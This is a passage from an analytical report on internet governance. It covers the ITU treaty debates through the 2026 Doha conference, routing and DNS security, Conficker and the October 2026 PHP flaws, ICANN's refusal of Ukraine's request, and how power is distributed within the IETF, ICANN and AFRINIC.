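The critics had better arguments about what governments might do at home. ARTICLE 19 feared that the vague clause on network security would legitimize censorship and surveillance. The treaty also applies to "authorized operating agencies," meaning companies that a state authorizes or recognizes to offer international telecommunication services to the public. The term's supporters said it covered no more companies than before, but a government that licenses its internet providers could argue otherwise. Russia declared when it signed that it regarded the internet as a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to make public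 policy for it. Pepper and Sharp thought this could mean Russia planned to apply the treaty to the internet regardless of its wording.

These are reasons to worry that a government might use the treaty as cover for filtering email or licensing internet providers, though most governments that want to do so already can under national law. The word "takeover" fairly describes what some delegations asked for in the first week, but not the treaty that 89 countries signed.

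### Why 89 countries signed it

Touré said the signers represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those not yet online, whom he put at 4.5 billion. He had an interest in presenting the conference as a success, but the treaty and its resolutions did contain things poorer countries wanted.

One of the new resolutions was meant to make it easier for landlocked countries to reach undersea cables, which they can do only through a neighbor's territory. New clauses called for clearer prices for mobile roaming and better access for people with disabilities. The clauses on telephone numbers mattered to countries that still earned money from incoming calls, because a phone company cannot bill correctly for a call if someone has disguised its origin. Delegates also used Resolution 5 to record concerns about fraud and about worsening voice quality on international calls.

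The African complaint about spam was also reasonable, because networks with little international capacity were paying to carry unwanted mail. But Pepper and Sharp noted that many delegates who supported the clause did not know the standard methods for blocking spam, which an industry working group had already published. That is a good reason to doubt that a treaty was the right remedy.

The case for the access clause is harder to judge. Sanctions can cut off services that ordinary people in Sudan or Cuba rely on, and those countries had few other places to complain. But the clause as adopted gives the right of access to states, so it would not help a Cuban whose own government blocked a website.

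So a country could sign for reasons that had little to do with ICANN or the root zone. The internet's existing institutions couldn't address most of these complaints, since neither the IETF nor ICANN deals with roaming charges, cable access or lost telephone revenue. The ITU did deal with these subjects, so governments that cared about them had reason to want its treaty updated.

The conference was also less secretive than its reputation suggests. The ITU opened a website for public comments beforehand, although it received only 31 submissions. It also webcast every full session, so anyone could watch the debate, though only governments could vote.

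### Two versions of one treaty

The 2012 ITRs took effect on January 1, 2015. The 1988 version stayed in force for the countries that had not accepted the new one. Under the general law of treaties, two countries that have both accepted the 2012 text apply it to each other. If only one has accepted it, they apply the 1988 text they share.

Pepper and Sharp had expected some of the countries that declined to sign in Dubai to join later. They also thought there might be another treaty conference in 2020, since delegates had asked the ITU to consider a review every eight years. No such conference took place. Instead, the ITU has set up three expert groups since 2016 to review the treaty, and they held 16 meetings in total. The last group finished in January 2026 without agreeing on what to do next, or even on whether it should go through the treaty clause by clause.

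The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that the group's members could not agree on whether anyone uses the ITRs. One group of members surveyed phone companies in its region and found none that relied on the treaty and no problems caused by having two versions of it. Another group surveyed its own region and found operators that refer to the ITRs in their contracts. Both findings could be correct, because commercial contracts have replaced the old system more completely in some places than in others. But each group's findings also matched the position it already held. Some members took a position in between, saying that most operators never mention the treaty in their contracts but depend on it to avoid the accounting rate system.

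Supporters of a revision wanted to add newer subjects, including satellite services, cybersecurity, online trade and AI. One participant, Hill, suggested clauses that would require the builders of AI systems used in international telecommunication networks to disclose their training data, and would bar those systems from having full autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Opponents replied that a treaty is too inflexible for technologies that change this quickly. The slow revision of the ITRs supports this argument. Governments waited 24 years to revise the 1988 text, then spent most of the next 14 debating whether to revise it again.

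The RCC, the post-Soviet group that includes Russia, attached a statement to the report calling for a new treaty conference. The RCC argued that Western governments block technology rules at the ITU while writing their own in regional agreements that other countries cannot join. It said countries content with the 1988 text could keep it but should not stop others from improving the treaty. The 1988 and 2012 versions have coexisted for more than a decade without obvious harm, which supports this argument. But if only its supporters revise the treaty, it will move further from the version everyone else follows, and the ITRs were originally meant to give countries a shared set of rules.

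A split like this would be more serious for AI. The countries that rejected the 2012 ITRs lost very little, because their networks already ran on commercial agreements and voluntary standards. If countries with frontier developers refused to sign a treaty on dangerous AI systems, the treaty would not cover the companies it was most important to include.

### Doha, November 2026

The experts sent four options to the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to set the organization's work and elect its leaders. Governments could stop discussing the ITRs, pause until they reached consensus on how to proceed, set up another expert group, or call a new treaty conference to revise or abolish the ITRs. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) lists only the last three.

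The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from November 9 to 27, 2026, with sides similar to those of 2012. Russia's group wanted a treaty conference and suggested that the host of the ITU's 2028 standards assembly could offer to host it. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) shows that European governments had agreed in June to oppose both a treaty conference and any substantive revision of the treaty. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that another treaty conference could repeat the 2012 split. On November 7, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, the decision under which the ITU reviews the treaty. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* pointed out that the proposal concerned the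 review process and would not itself have changed how anyone manages the internet.

Other proposals that governments sent to Doha were directly about the internet, covering its identifiers, the security of the DNS and the terms on which networks connect. The ITU already has several resolutions on the internet, including Resolution 102, which concerns its role in "the management of Internet resources, including domain names and addresses" (ITU, 2026). The Internet Society opposed any move to give the ITU work that ICANN and the IETF already do. It also opposed rules that would make the sender of internet traffic pay for its delivery, arguing that they would raise costs for small operators and hurt users in developing countries. Supporters of such payments in Dubai had hoped they would increase their phone companies' income.

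Governments' decisions in Doha on Resolution 146 and the identifier proposals are not yet public. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had resolved these issues. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the official record of the decisions, on November 27, but restricted access to authorized users.

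The public summaries are no substitute for the text of the decision. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reported that the 179 countries present had reached consensus on priorities that included AI, connectivity and space communications. Of these, 158 signed the Final Acts. That is a much larger share than in Dubai, but the Final Acts cover three weeks of decisions on many subjects, so a signature reveals little about a country's view of any one of them. The ITU's announcements also tend to be positive. On the day that 55 countries declined to sign in 2012, it announced in a press release that delegates had agreed a new global treaty. Governments more likely extended or paused the review than decided to hold another treaty conference, which would have been big news, but that is a guess until the ITU publishes the text.

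## How well has the distributed model handled security threats?

The network operators, software makers and domain registries that run the internet do most of the work of securing it. They have contained some serious threats without a central authority. But they have often been slow, because a security measure can protect other people more than it protects the organization that pays for it.

### Why each network has reason to wait

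Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and neighboring networks pass these announcements on. The protocol has no built-in way to check them, a weakness that APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025) calls "trust by default." In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. A carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement to the rest of the world, and many users could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

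The Hong Kong carrier could have stopped this by filtering out false announcements from its customers, but it would have paid for the filter while YouTube and its viewers got most of the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks A and B each have a payoff of 10 when neither filters. A network that filters loses 2 and gains 1, while the other network gains 4 because it no longer receives false routes from the first. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

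| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 13, 13 | 9, 14 |
| A does not filter | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

If B filters, A gets 14 by not filtering and 13 by filtering. If B does not filter, A gets 10 by not filtering and 9 by filtering. A is better off not filtering in either case, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 10 each when they could have had 13 each by both filtering.

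Unlike a network choosing a shared protocol, A loses 1 by filtering no matter what it expects B to do. A will filter only if the payoffs change, for example if a customer pays it more than 1 extra for a filtered service or a regulator fines it more than 1 for not filtering. A frontier developer that delays a model to check whether it would help hackers has a similar problem, since it bears the cost of the delay and most of the potential victims are not its customers.

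### Routing security since 2012

In 2012 the IETF published the design of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system for checking BGP announcements. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce them. Other networks compare each announcement with these records and reject any that conflict. If an address block has no record, they normally accept the announcement.

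Signing takes little effort and protects the signer's own addresses, but only on networks that filter. Filtering has the incentive problem shown in the table. Large carriers had a big effect on adoption because when a carrier that connects thousands of smaller networks starts to filter, false routes stop there, and signing becomes more useful to everyone whose traffic crosses it. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes in 2019. Sparkle, an Italian carrier with a global network, followed in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. The network monitoring company Kentik (2025) found that deliberately invalid test routes were reaching fewer networks than before.

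Signed records took 12 years to cover most of the internet's IPv4 routes. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) dates that milestone to May 1, 2024. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 2.0% were invalid and 37.7% had no record, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The valid share had grown by about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives 67.43% for June 29, but that figure comes from a different count and includes any route with a record, so the difference does not show that adoption rose seven points in four months.

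Large buyers and governments also helped. Amazon's cloud business requires customers who bring their own addresses to sign a record for them first. The Dutch government decided in 2023 that its own networks should use RPKI by the end of 2024, and in a September 2024 plan, the White House urged American agencies and companies to adopt it. China, long the largest holdout, signed most of its routes within weeks, according to Kentik. A few state-owned carriers run most of China's networks, which probably made this easier.

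Gouda, Fontugne and Testart found in *ru-RPKI-ready* that some important address holders still face significant barriers to using RPKI. In North America, for example, organizations that received addresses before the registries existed have had to sign a contract with ARIN before they could use its RPKI service.

Even complete adoption of RPKI would leave gaps. An attacker can forge a path that ends at the rightful network, which a check of the origin alone will not catch. A newer kind of record helps expose such paths by listing the carriers each network uses, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). RPKI also gives attackers a new target. In January 2024 a hacker logged in to Orange España's account at Europe's address registry with the password "ripeadmin" and changed the company's records. Other networks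 correctly followed the altered records and rejected many of the company's real routes as invalid, so its customers lost service.

### Signed domain names

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, has had a slower start. A domain's owner signs the answers to requests for its website's address, and the server that looks them up can verify the signature through a chain of keys that leads to the root zone. Without DNSSEC, a computer cannot distinguish a true answer from a forged one. The IETF published a first version in 1997 and the version now in use in 2005, but ICANN, Verisign and the US government did not sign the root zone until July 2010.

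By the mid-2020s, only about one .com name in 25 had a DNSSEC signature, and roughly a third of internet users relied on servers that checked these signatures. Most website owners had little to gain from DNSSEC because websites already used certificates to prove their identity to browsers. A mistake with DNSSEC can also make a domain unreachable. In September 2021, some users of Slack, a workplace messaging company, couldn't reach it for about a day after it tried and failed to turn DNSSEC on.

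Adoption was much higher where a government required signing or registries rewarded it. In 2008 the US government told federal agencies to sign their .gov names. The registries for Sweden and the Netherlands gave registrars a discount on each signed name, and more than half the names in both countries' domains are now signed, using the same technology as in .com. Hosting companies in those countries may also have been unusually keen on signing, but the contrast with .com suggests that even a small discount can raise adoption more than years of encouragement.

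### Conficker

In 2009, companies, researchers and registries had to organize much faster to contain a worm called Conficker. It had appeared the previous November, four weeks after Microsoft fixed the flaw that the worm used to break into Windows computers. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January. Conficker joined infected computers into a botnet, a network that its author could command remotely.

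Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them for orders. The worm's author could calculate the same list and had to register only one name to reach the machines. Once researchers had analyzed the code, they could also calculate the lists and register the names first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that Support Intelligence, a security company, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense when it asked ICANN for financial relief on January 28, 2009.

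On February 3, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, independent researchers and the companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. The registries themselves agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees. The group also needed cooperation from China's registry and expected it to be difficult to get, but Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. Antivirus companies and universities joined, and the participants became known as the Conficker Working Group.

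The author responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, starting on April 1. ICANN's staff had about three weeks to find someone with authority at each registry. Most were country-code registries, which generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Some refused to block anything without a court order, which was a serious obstacle because the list changed every day. Most registries cooperated, and April 1 passed without incident.

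The defenders had almost no room for error. Each machine with the new version tried 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so if the defenders missed a single name, about 10,000 of every million machines would try it that day.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group, who thought their biggest success was preventing the worm's author from taking control of the botnet. That is a little generous, because the group missed at least two domain names in March, and nearly a million computers moved to the newer version despite its efforts. On April 8 the worm's author sent out another update directly from one infected computer to another, without using domain names. The group kept millions of machines with the older versions out of the author's reach, but nobody knows whether that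 is why a major attack never came.

Members considered the cleanup their biggest failure. At least five million computers were still infected, and one member told the Rendon Group that some companies would pay to clean their own networks but no one would pay to clean the internet as a whole. Members also complained that the US government took information from them and gave little back, and one described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge."

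The volunteers were exhausted after a few months, and some country registries stopped blocking domain names because of the cost and legal doubts. Piscitello concluded that blocking does not scale, because a malware author can add names and registries faster than defenders can recruit help. ICANN afterward set up a formal way for registries to request contract waivers during an attack. Yet none of the members interviewed wanted a standing organization to manage every threat, because they expected the next one to need different people. Some suggested hiring two or three staff to check the lists and keep track of the volunteers' work.

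### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Conficker's author needed four weeks to exploit a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. In October 2026, attackers were trying to exploit a flaw in PHP before there was a fix. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. A small group of developers maintains it with support from the nonprofit PHP Foundation.

An outside audit found signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Each option risked breaking existing software or causing new problems, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. The work stopped and restarted for months. The IETF's rough consensus process would not have set a deadline either.

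AI made it urgent to fix the PHP flaw. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given selected researchers and open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. On August 11, 2026, Calif, a security company in that program, reported a way to run code on PHP servers. Another company, Wiz, followed with its own report on August 24, and OpenAI sent further methods of attack in September. All three companies agreed not to disclose their findings until PHP's developers had a fix.

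The secret did not quite last. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reconstructs what happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | The flaws' official ID numbers leak; PHP moves its release up by a day; Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
| October 21, morning | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix more than six hours early |
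| October 21, afternoon | PHP releases fixes for four versions of the language |

(The Amazon report comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).)

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had released the fix early because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit and accused the company of breaking the agreement on its own. Lorenc also said his team had used a frontier AI model to find the same flaws the night a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky asked others not to speculate about a serious flaw he had found in the domain name system, and the details stayed out of public view until 13 days after the fix. After a similar hint today, defenders may have only a few hours, which is a problem for any group that relies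 on secrecy.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 while they installed the fixes. Attacks increased soon after the release, and many servers ran outdated versions (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). But nine days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The flaws may have been harder to exploit than the first warnings implied. One required a request to hit a memory limit at a precise moment (PHP Foundation, 2026, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*).

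Several companies, a nonprofit and a handful of developers fixed a flaw in most of the world's websites in about ten weeks, without any government in charge. They might have done it two years earlier with more people. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Those companies had the same reason to let someone else pay as the networks in the table.

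### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Nearly everyone wanted to stop Conficker, including the Chinese government. ICANN had a harder choice when one state asked it to act against another. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and the Soviet-era domain .su. It also asked ICANN to shut down the root servers in Russia and help cancel the certificates that Russian websites use. It separately asked Europe's address registry to withdraw addresses from its Russian members.

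ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's requests on March 2, saying that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the internet working, whatever the provocation. ICANN could not have done everything Ukraine asked anyway, because it does not issue website certificates and independent organizations run most of the root servers. The address registry also refused.

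ICANN had good practical reasons not to remove .ru. Removal would have cut Russians off from independent news sites as well as government ones, with little effect on the Russian army. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to prepare its own national domain name system, and expulsion would have given it, and perhaps other countries, a strong reason to use one. ICANN would also have had to decide which later wars deserved the same response. Governments that had complained since 2003 about American power over their domains would have taken the removal as proof of that power.

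The case against neutrality is that it also has consequences. Russian state media and agencies kept using domain names that ICANN's system supported while Russian forces attacked Ukraine's communications. In March 2022, a group of network engineers, researchers and politicians proposed a compromise. They opposed disconnecting a whole country but wanted the internet community to list military and propaganda sites that network operators could choose to block. This would have kept most Russians online, but someone would still have had to decide which sites counted as propaganda.

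ICANN was probably right to refuse, because the harm to the shared naming system would have been large and the military benefit small. But its neutrality is limited because, as an American corporation, it must obey US sanctions. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a license that allowed domain registration and other internet services for Russia to continue. If the Treasury had decided otherwise, ICANN could have been in a much more awkward position.

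Similar arguments come up over ordinary crime. ICANN's definition of domain abuse doesn't cover a site's content. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, some participants think this lets scammers escape, while others fear that a broader role would lead to censorship and make ICANN more political.

### What governments kept for themselves

Registries can block a domain, but they cannot arrest anyone or promise that an army will not attack a power grid. Governments have handled online crime and conflict through agreements among themselves.

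| Agreement or body | What it commits states to | Role of non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Outlaw hacking and related crimes; give police powers over data; help foreign investigators | They advise and attend conferences; governments decide |
| UN norms (2015) | Eleven voluntary rules of conduct | Experts chosen by governments wrote them |
| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Outlaw listed crimes and share electronic evidence, once in force | They attended and commented; governments decided |
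| Permanent UN mechanism (2026) | No new legal duties | Still in dispute |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, drew up the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and about 80 countries have joined it, including the United States and Japan. Each must keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests from foreign police. Russia, China and India have not joined. Russia objects to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government, provided that someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents.

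Russia instead promoted a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no one used a computer to commit it. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that governments could use this against critics, although the treaty lets countries refuse some requests. The Stimson Center found that the rules on attending the negotiations were not especially restrictive, but that negotiators mostly disregarded what civil society groups told them.

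States have been more reluctant to accept binding rules on their own conduct than to make them for criminals. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms with no legal force, including norms against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime and attacking its computer emergency response teams. A working group open to all UN members continued the talks until 2025. A single government could keep out many of the companies and civil society groups that applied to attend, and both Russia and Ukraine used this power.

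A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group and first met in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Delegates discussed how to apply the 11 norms, use a directory of national contacts, and help poorer countries strengthen their defenses, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). They did not settle whether the UN should work on the existing norms or write a binding treaty. Two specialist groups, one on threats and one on helping poorer countries, are due to meet for the first time in December 2026, and non-state organizations are supposed to have a larger role in them.

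Some governments are also giving companies new powers. On August 12, 2026, President Trump authorized vetted American companies to carry out cyberattacks on foreign criminal groups if the government approves each operation in writing. DENIC noted that commentators compared this to the letters of marque that kings once gave privateers. Companies acting under the order need permission only from the US government, and their targets may be in countries that have not agreed. The companies that helped contain Conficker, by contrast, had to persuade registries in more than 100 places to cooperate.

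## Who has power inside the multistakeholder bodies?

People can join most multistakeholder bodies without anyone's permission, much as the researchers who set out to contain Conficker could start without it. Supporters say this openness spreads power, and it does let in people whom a treaty conference would keep out. But influence also depends on who can afford to keep attending and who holds the votes, contracts and money.

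### Engineers and their employers

Employers pay most of the IETF's active participants to take part. A standard can take years of drafts and calls, plus meetings three times a year on different continents. An equipment maker can treat that as a normal business cost, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Cisco's employees have written more RFCs than any other company's.

RFC authorship has become somewhat more geographically diverse. Stephen McQuistin and colleagues analyzed more than 8,000 RFCs in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) and found that the North American share of authors fell from about three quarters in 2001 to less than half in 2020. Europeans accounted for most of the change, and authors from Africa and South America remained rare.

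The IETF has an unusual safeguard against a company taking over its leadership. A nominating committee picks the leaders, and the IETF draws the committee's ten voting members by lot from recent participants who volunteer, no more than two of whom may share an employer. But the committee can choose only people who have time for the job, and an area director's work can take half the week or more. The five people who chaired the IETF between 2007 and 2025 came from a security consultancy, Ericsson, Cisco, NetApp and Carnegie Mellon University. All were based in North America or Europe.

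Big companies' influence in the IETF falls short of capture, which means control of a rule-making body by the interests it is meant to govern. The companies compete with one another, and under rough consensus a single engineer with a sound objection can hold up a proposal they all support. They have more influence over what the IETF works on than over what it decides. If a problem mainly affects small networks in poor countries, there may never be anyone with the time to write a draft about it.

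### Attendance, money and votes at ICANN

ICANN's 85th meeting had 2,195 participants, 1,517 of them in person, and sessions averaged 47 people in the room. Lu Heng cites these figures in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* to argue that attendance has been mistaken for a mandate. He distinguishes people affected by a decision from people who have authorized it. Lu has a stake in weakening these institutions because he is the businessman behind Cloud Innovation, which has been fighting Africa's address registry in court since 2021. The average is also low partly because ICANN runs many specialist sessions at once, but Lu is right that 47 people cannot speak for billions of users.

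Almost all of ICANN's operating income, roughly $150 million a year, comes from fees that registries and registrars pay on domain names, and Verisign pays the most. Critics worry about this less than they would if the money were a donation, because the companies' contracts require the fees, so Verisign cannot stop paying when it dislikes a decision.

The voting rules give the industry firmer protection. The council that manages policy for generic domains votes in two houses. Registries and registrars make up one, while other businesses, trademark owners and noncommercial groups share the other. A new policy needs a majority in both houses, so the companies that would have to follow it can block it but cannot pass it alone.

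Leibovitch (2025), writing on the mailing list for ICANN's user community, called the multistakeholder model a "smokescreen" that lets an industry regulate itself. He said nobody mentioned ICANN when experts discussed good examples of multistakeholder governance, though he thought the technical committees did their job well. This is one participant's experience.

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), by the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte, draws on interviews with 467 ICANN participants and on the views of elites outside the organization. Participants had fairly high confidence in ICANN on average. Board members had the most, and outsiders had less than participants. In a later article, Jongen and Scholte reported that many participants saw large inequalities of influence inside ICANN, but that these participants generally had about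 as much confidence in it as those who didn't.

These results suggest that people can accept an unequal process if they think it works. The results probably also overstate support for ICANN, because the 467 people in the sample were unlikely to include anyone who gave up on it years ago or could never afford to attend.

### Who applied for new domains in 2026

The 2026 round of applications for new top-level domains, the first since 2012, is a more concrete test of access. ICANN charged $227,000 to evaluate each application. It received 1,663 applications and payment for 1,616 of them, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026), a summary of ICANN's announcements. On November 17 ICANN confirmed that 1,610 would go ahead, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. The table compares these figures with the 2012 figures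 in ICANN's *ASP Prospective and Pipeline Applicant Report* (2025).

| Region | Applications, 2012 | Applications, 2026 | Applicants approved for support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 911 (47%) | 864 (54%) | 14 |
| Europe | 675 (35%) | 504 (31%) | 4 |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 303 (16%) | 215 (13%) | 30 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 (1.2%) | 11 (0.7%) | 1 |
| Africa | 17 (0.9%) | 16 (1.0%) | 7 |
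| Total | 1,930 | 1,610 | 56 |

Africa and Latin America together filed 2.1% of applications in 2012 and 1.7% in 2026, even though ICANN had spent years trying to attract applicants from poorer countries. Its support program cut the evaluation fee by 75–85%, to between $34,050 and $56,750. In August 2025 ICANN's committees for governments and ordinary users told the board of their "deep concern" about the program, according to CircleID's *New gTLD Program's Credibility Questioned Amid Weak Global Uptake*. By then, fewer than 20 applicants had qualified, and a third of the submissions came from North America.

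Interest picked up later. ICANN's board had budgeted for 45 supported applicants, and in March 2026 ICANN staff asked the board for up to $4.9 million more. According to ICANN's final figures, 78 organizations applied for support and 56 received it, compared with one in 2012. But North America had 14 of the 56, while Africa and Latin America had eight between them.

ICANN approved 56 organizations for a discount. Each still had to apply for a domain, although DENIC described the 56 as domain applications. By mid-November, 50 applications from supported organizations remained.

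Five companies filed 661 of the 1,615 applications for new top-level domains that ICANN published in October, or 41%. The largest applicant was Identity Digital, with 216, according to DN Journal's *The Results Are in From ICANN's New gTLD Reveal Day*. It already ran more than 270 top-level domains. DENIC instead named the Link Freedom Group, another of the five, as the largest applicant, with 316 domains. The group filed 158 applications and named a second choice in each, which makes 316 if second choices are counted separately. ICANN's *Applications* database lists a second choice as a separate record but counts the pair as one application.

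Africa's 16 applications for new generic top-level domains may overstate African access. CircleID's *ICANN's New gTLD Round Draws 16 African Applications* attributes ten of them to a Seychelles company that Lu Heng controls.

The 2026 round shows that the same regions and several of the same companies can still lead in applications 14 years later, even when the procedure is open to everyone and offers a generous discount. The low numbers from other regions do not prove that ICANN shut anyone out. A business in Nairobi may be happy with a .ke or .com name, and running a top-level domain involves years of other costs after the evaluation fee.

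### Who stopped the sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the nonprofit that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups held many of the roughly ten million .org names. Less than five months before the deal, ICANN had removed the limit on .org price increases. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's former chief executive, was advising Ethos.

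Hundreds of nonprofits protested the sale of the .org registry, but people with .org names had no vote on it. The Internet Society's trustees had approved the sale, and ICANN's community had no formal power over a deal between two outside organizations. ICANN's board could block the deal because ICANN's contract with the registry required the board's consent to a change of control.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, also had a say because he supervised nonprofits incorporated in the state, including ICANN. On April 15, 2020, he urged the board to refuse. The board refused on April 30, objecting to turning a nonprofit into a company that would answer to investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the deal would place on the registry.

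The protests probably made both the board and Becerra more willing to act. But the sale failed because of a contract clause and pressure from Becerra, the California attorney general, whom only Californians had elected. Leibovitch's complaint that ICANN answers to no outsider except the holder of that office is exaggerated, but it fits this case fairly well.

### AFRINIC and the courts

AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, is the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean. Starting in 2013, it gave Lu's company, Cloud Innovation, 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses in four blocks, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, an investigation by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus. At an illustrative price of $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million, or 20 times AFRINIC's 2025 revenue of $6.3 million.

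On March 10, 2021, the registry AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation that the company was in breach of its contract. A judge granted the company an injunction on March 29 and set it aside on July 7, and the company lost its appeal, according to AFRINIC's update to its members, *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*. Cloud Innovation also tried to freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts that July and won another injunction in December. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* has more than 30 entries, some from Seychelles.

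AFRINIC was already in trouble. In 2019 it had dismissed a senior employee over the suspected theft of millions of addresses. As directors' terms ran out, legal disputes delayed the elections to replace them. By the summer of 2025 the registry had gone nearly three years without a functioning board, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements*.

Mauritius's Supreme Court appointed a receiver, an official who takes charge of a troubled company, for AFRINIC on September 12, 2023. AFRINIC appealed. On October 15, 2024, the court restored the order and gave the receiver two months to hold elections, as the NRO announced. He missed that deadline. Gowtamsingh Dabee took over as receiver on February 12, 2025, according to *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), a briefing by ISPA, a group of South African internet providers.

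Dabee held an election on June 23, 2025, then annulled it over suspected misuse of powers of attorney, the documents that let one person vote on another's behalf. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) had already accused a group run by Lu of campaigning to sway, and sometimes buy, votes. In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC under a liquidator of the company's choice, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that relied on the registry. The government responded by giving AFRINIC a special status under company law.

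Members finally elected a board in September 2025, with a record turnout. Some of what followed looks like a recovery:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 14, 2026 | The court lets ICANN join the dissolution case |
| Mid-2026 | AFRINIC holds further elections in Nairobi |
| August 24, 2026 | The board names Mike Silber chief executive from January 1, 2027 |
| October 9, 2026 | Cloud Innovation appears as a member on Mauritius's company register |
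| October 29, 2026 | The receiver demands its removal |
| November 18, 2026 | AFRINIC schedules six draft policies for discussion in Cape Town |

The October entry matters because a member under company law can have a say in appointing directors, while an ordinary address holder may have fewer rights. Nkosi (2026) reported in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of June 11, 2025, and AFRINIC on an oral ruling eight days later that called the company "simply a resource member." The case over AFRINIC's dissolution is also unresolved. A judge who spoke to Vitus anonymously expected it to return to court in February 2027.

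A court put the receiver in charge of AFRINIC, the receiver organized the election, and the new board needed his consent to hire Silber as chief executive. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*, a German newsletter article, describes the consent requirement as the most revealing part of the news. These events are evidence against DENIC's view that the appointment was a sign the community can manage a crisis "without external interference." Silber spent nine years on ICANN's board and sits on the board of the .org registry, so AFRINIC gets an experienced chief executive from a fairly small circle of people.

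The registry kept operating. AFRINIC told members in March 2026 that the receiver had been approving new addresses over Cloud Innovation's objections, and its reserves grew by 8.6% in 2025 despite the legal bills. But AFRINIC's rules depended on members accepting decisions they disliked. Cloud Innovation, which had a fortune at stake and good lawyers, refused to, and the other members could do little without the courts.

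### Open standards and concentrated services

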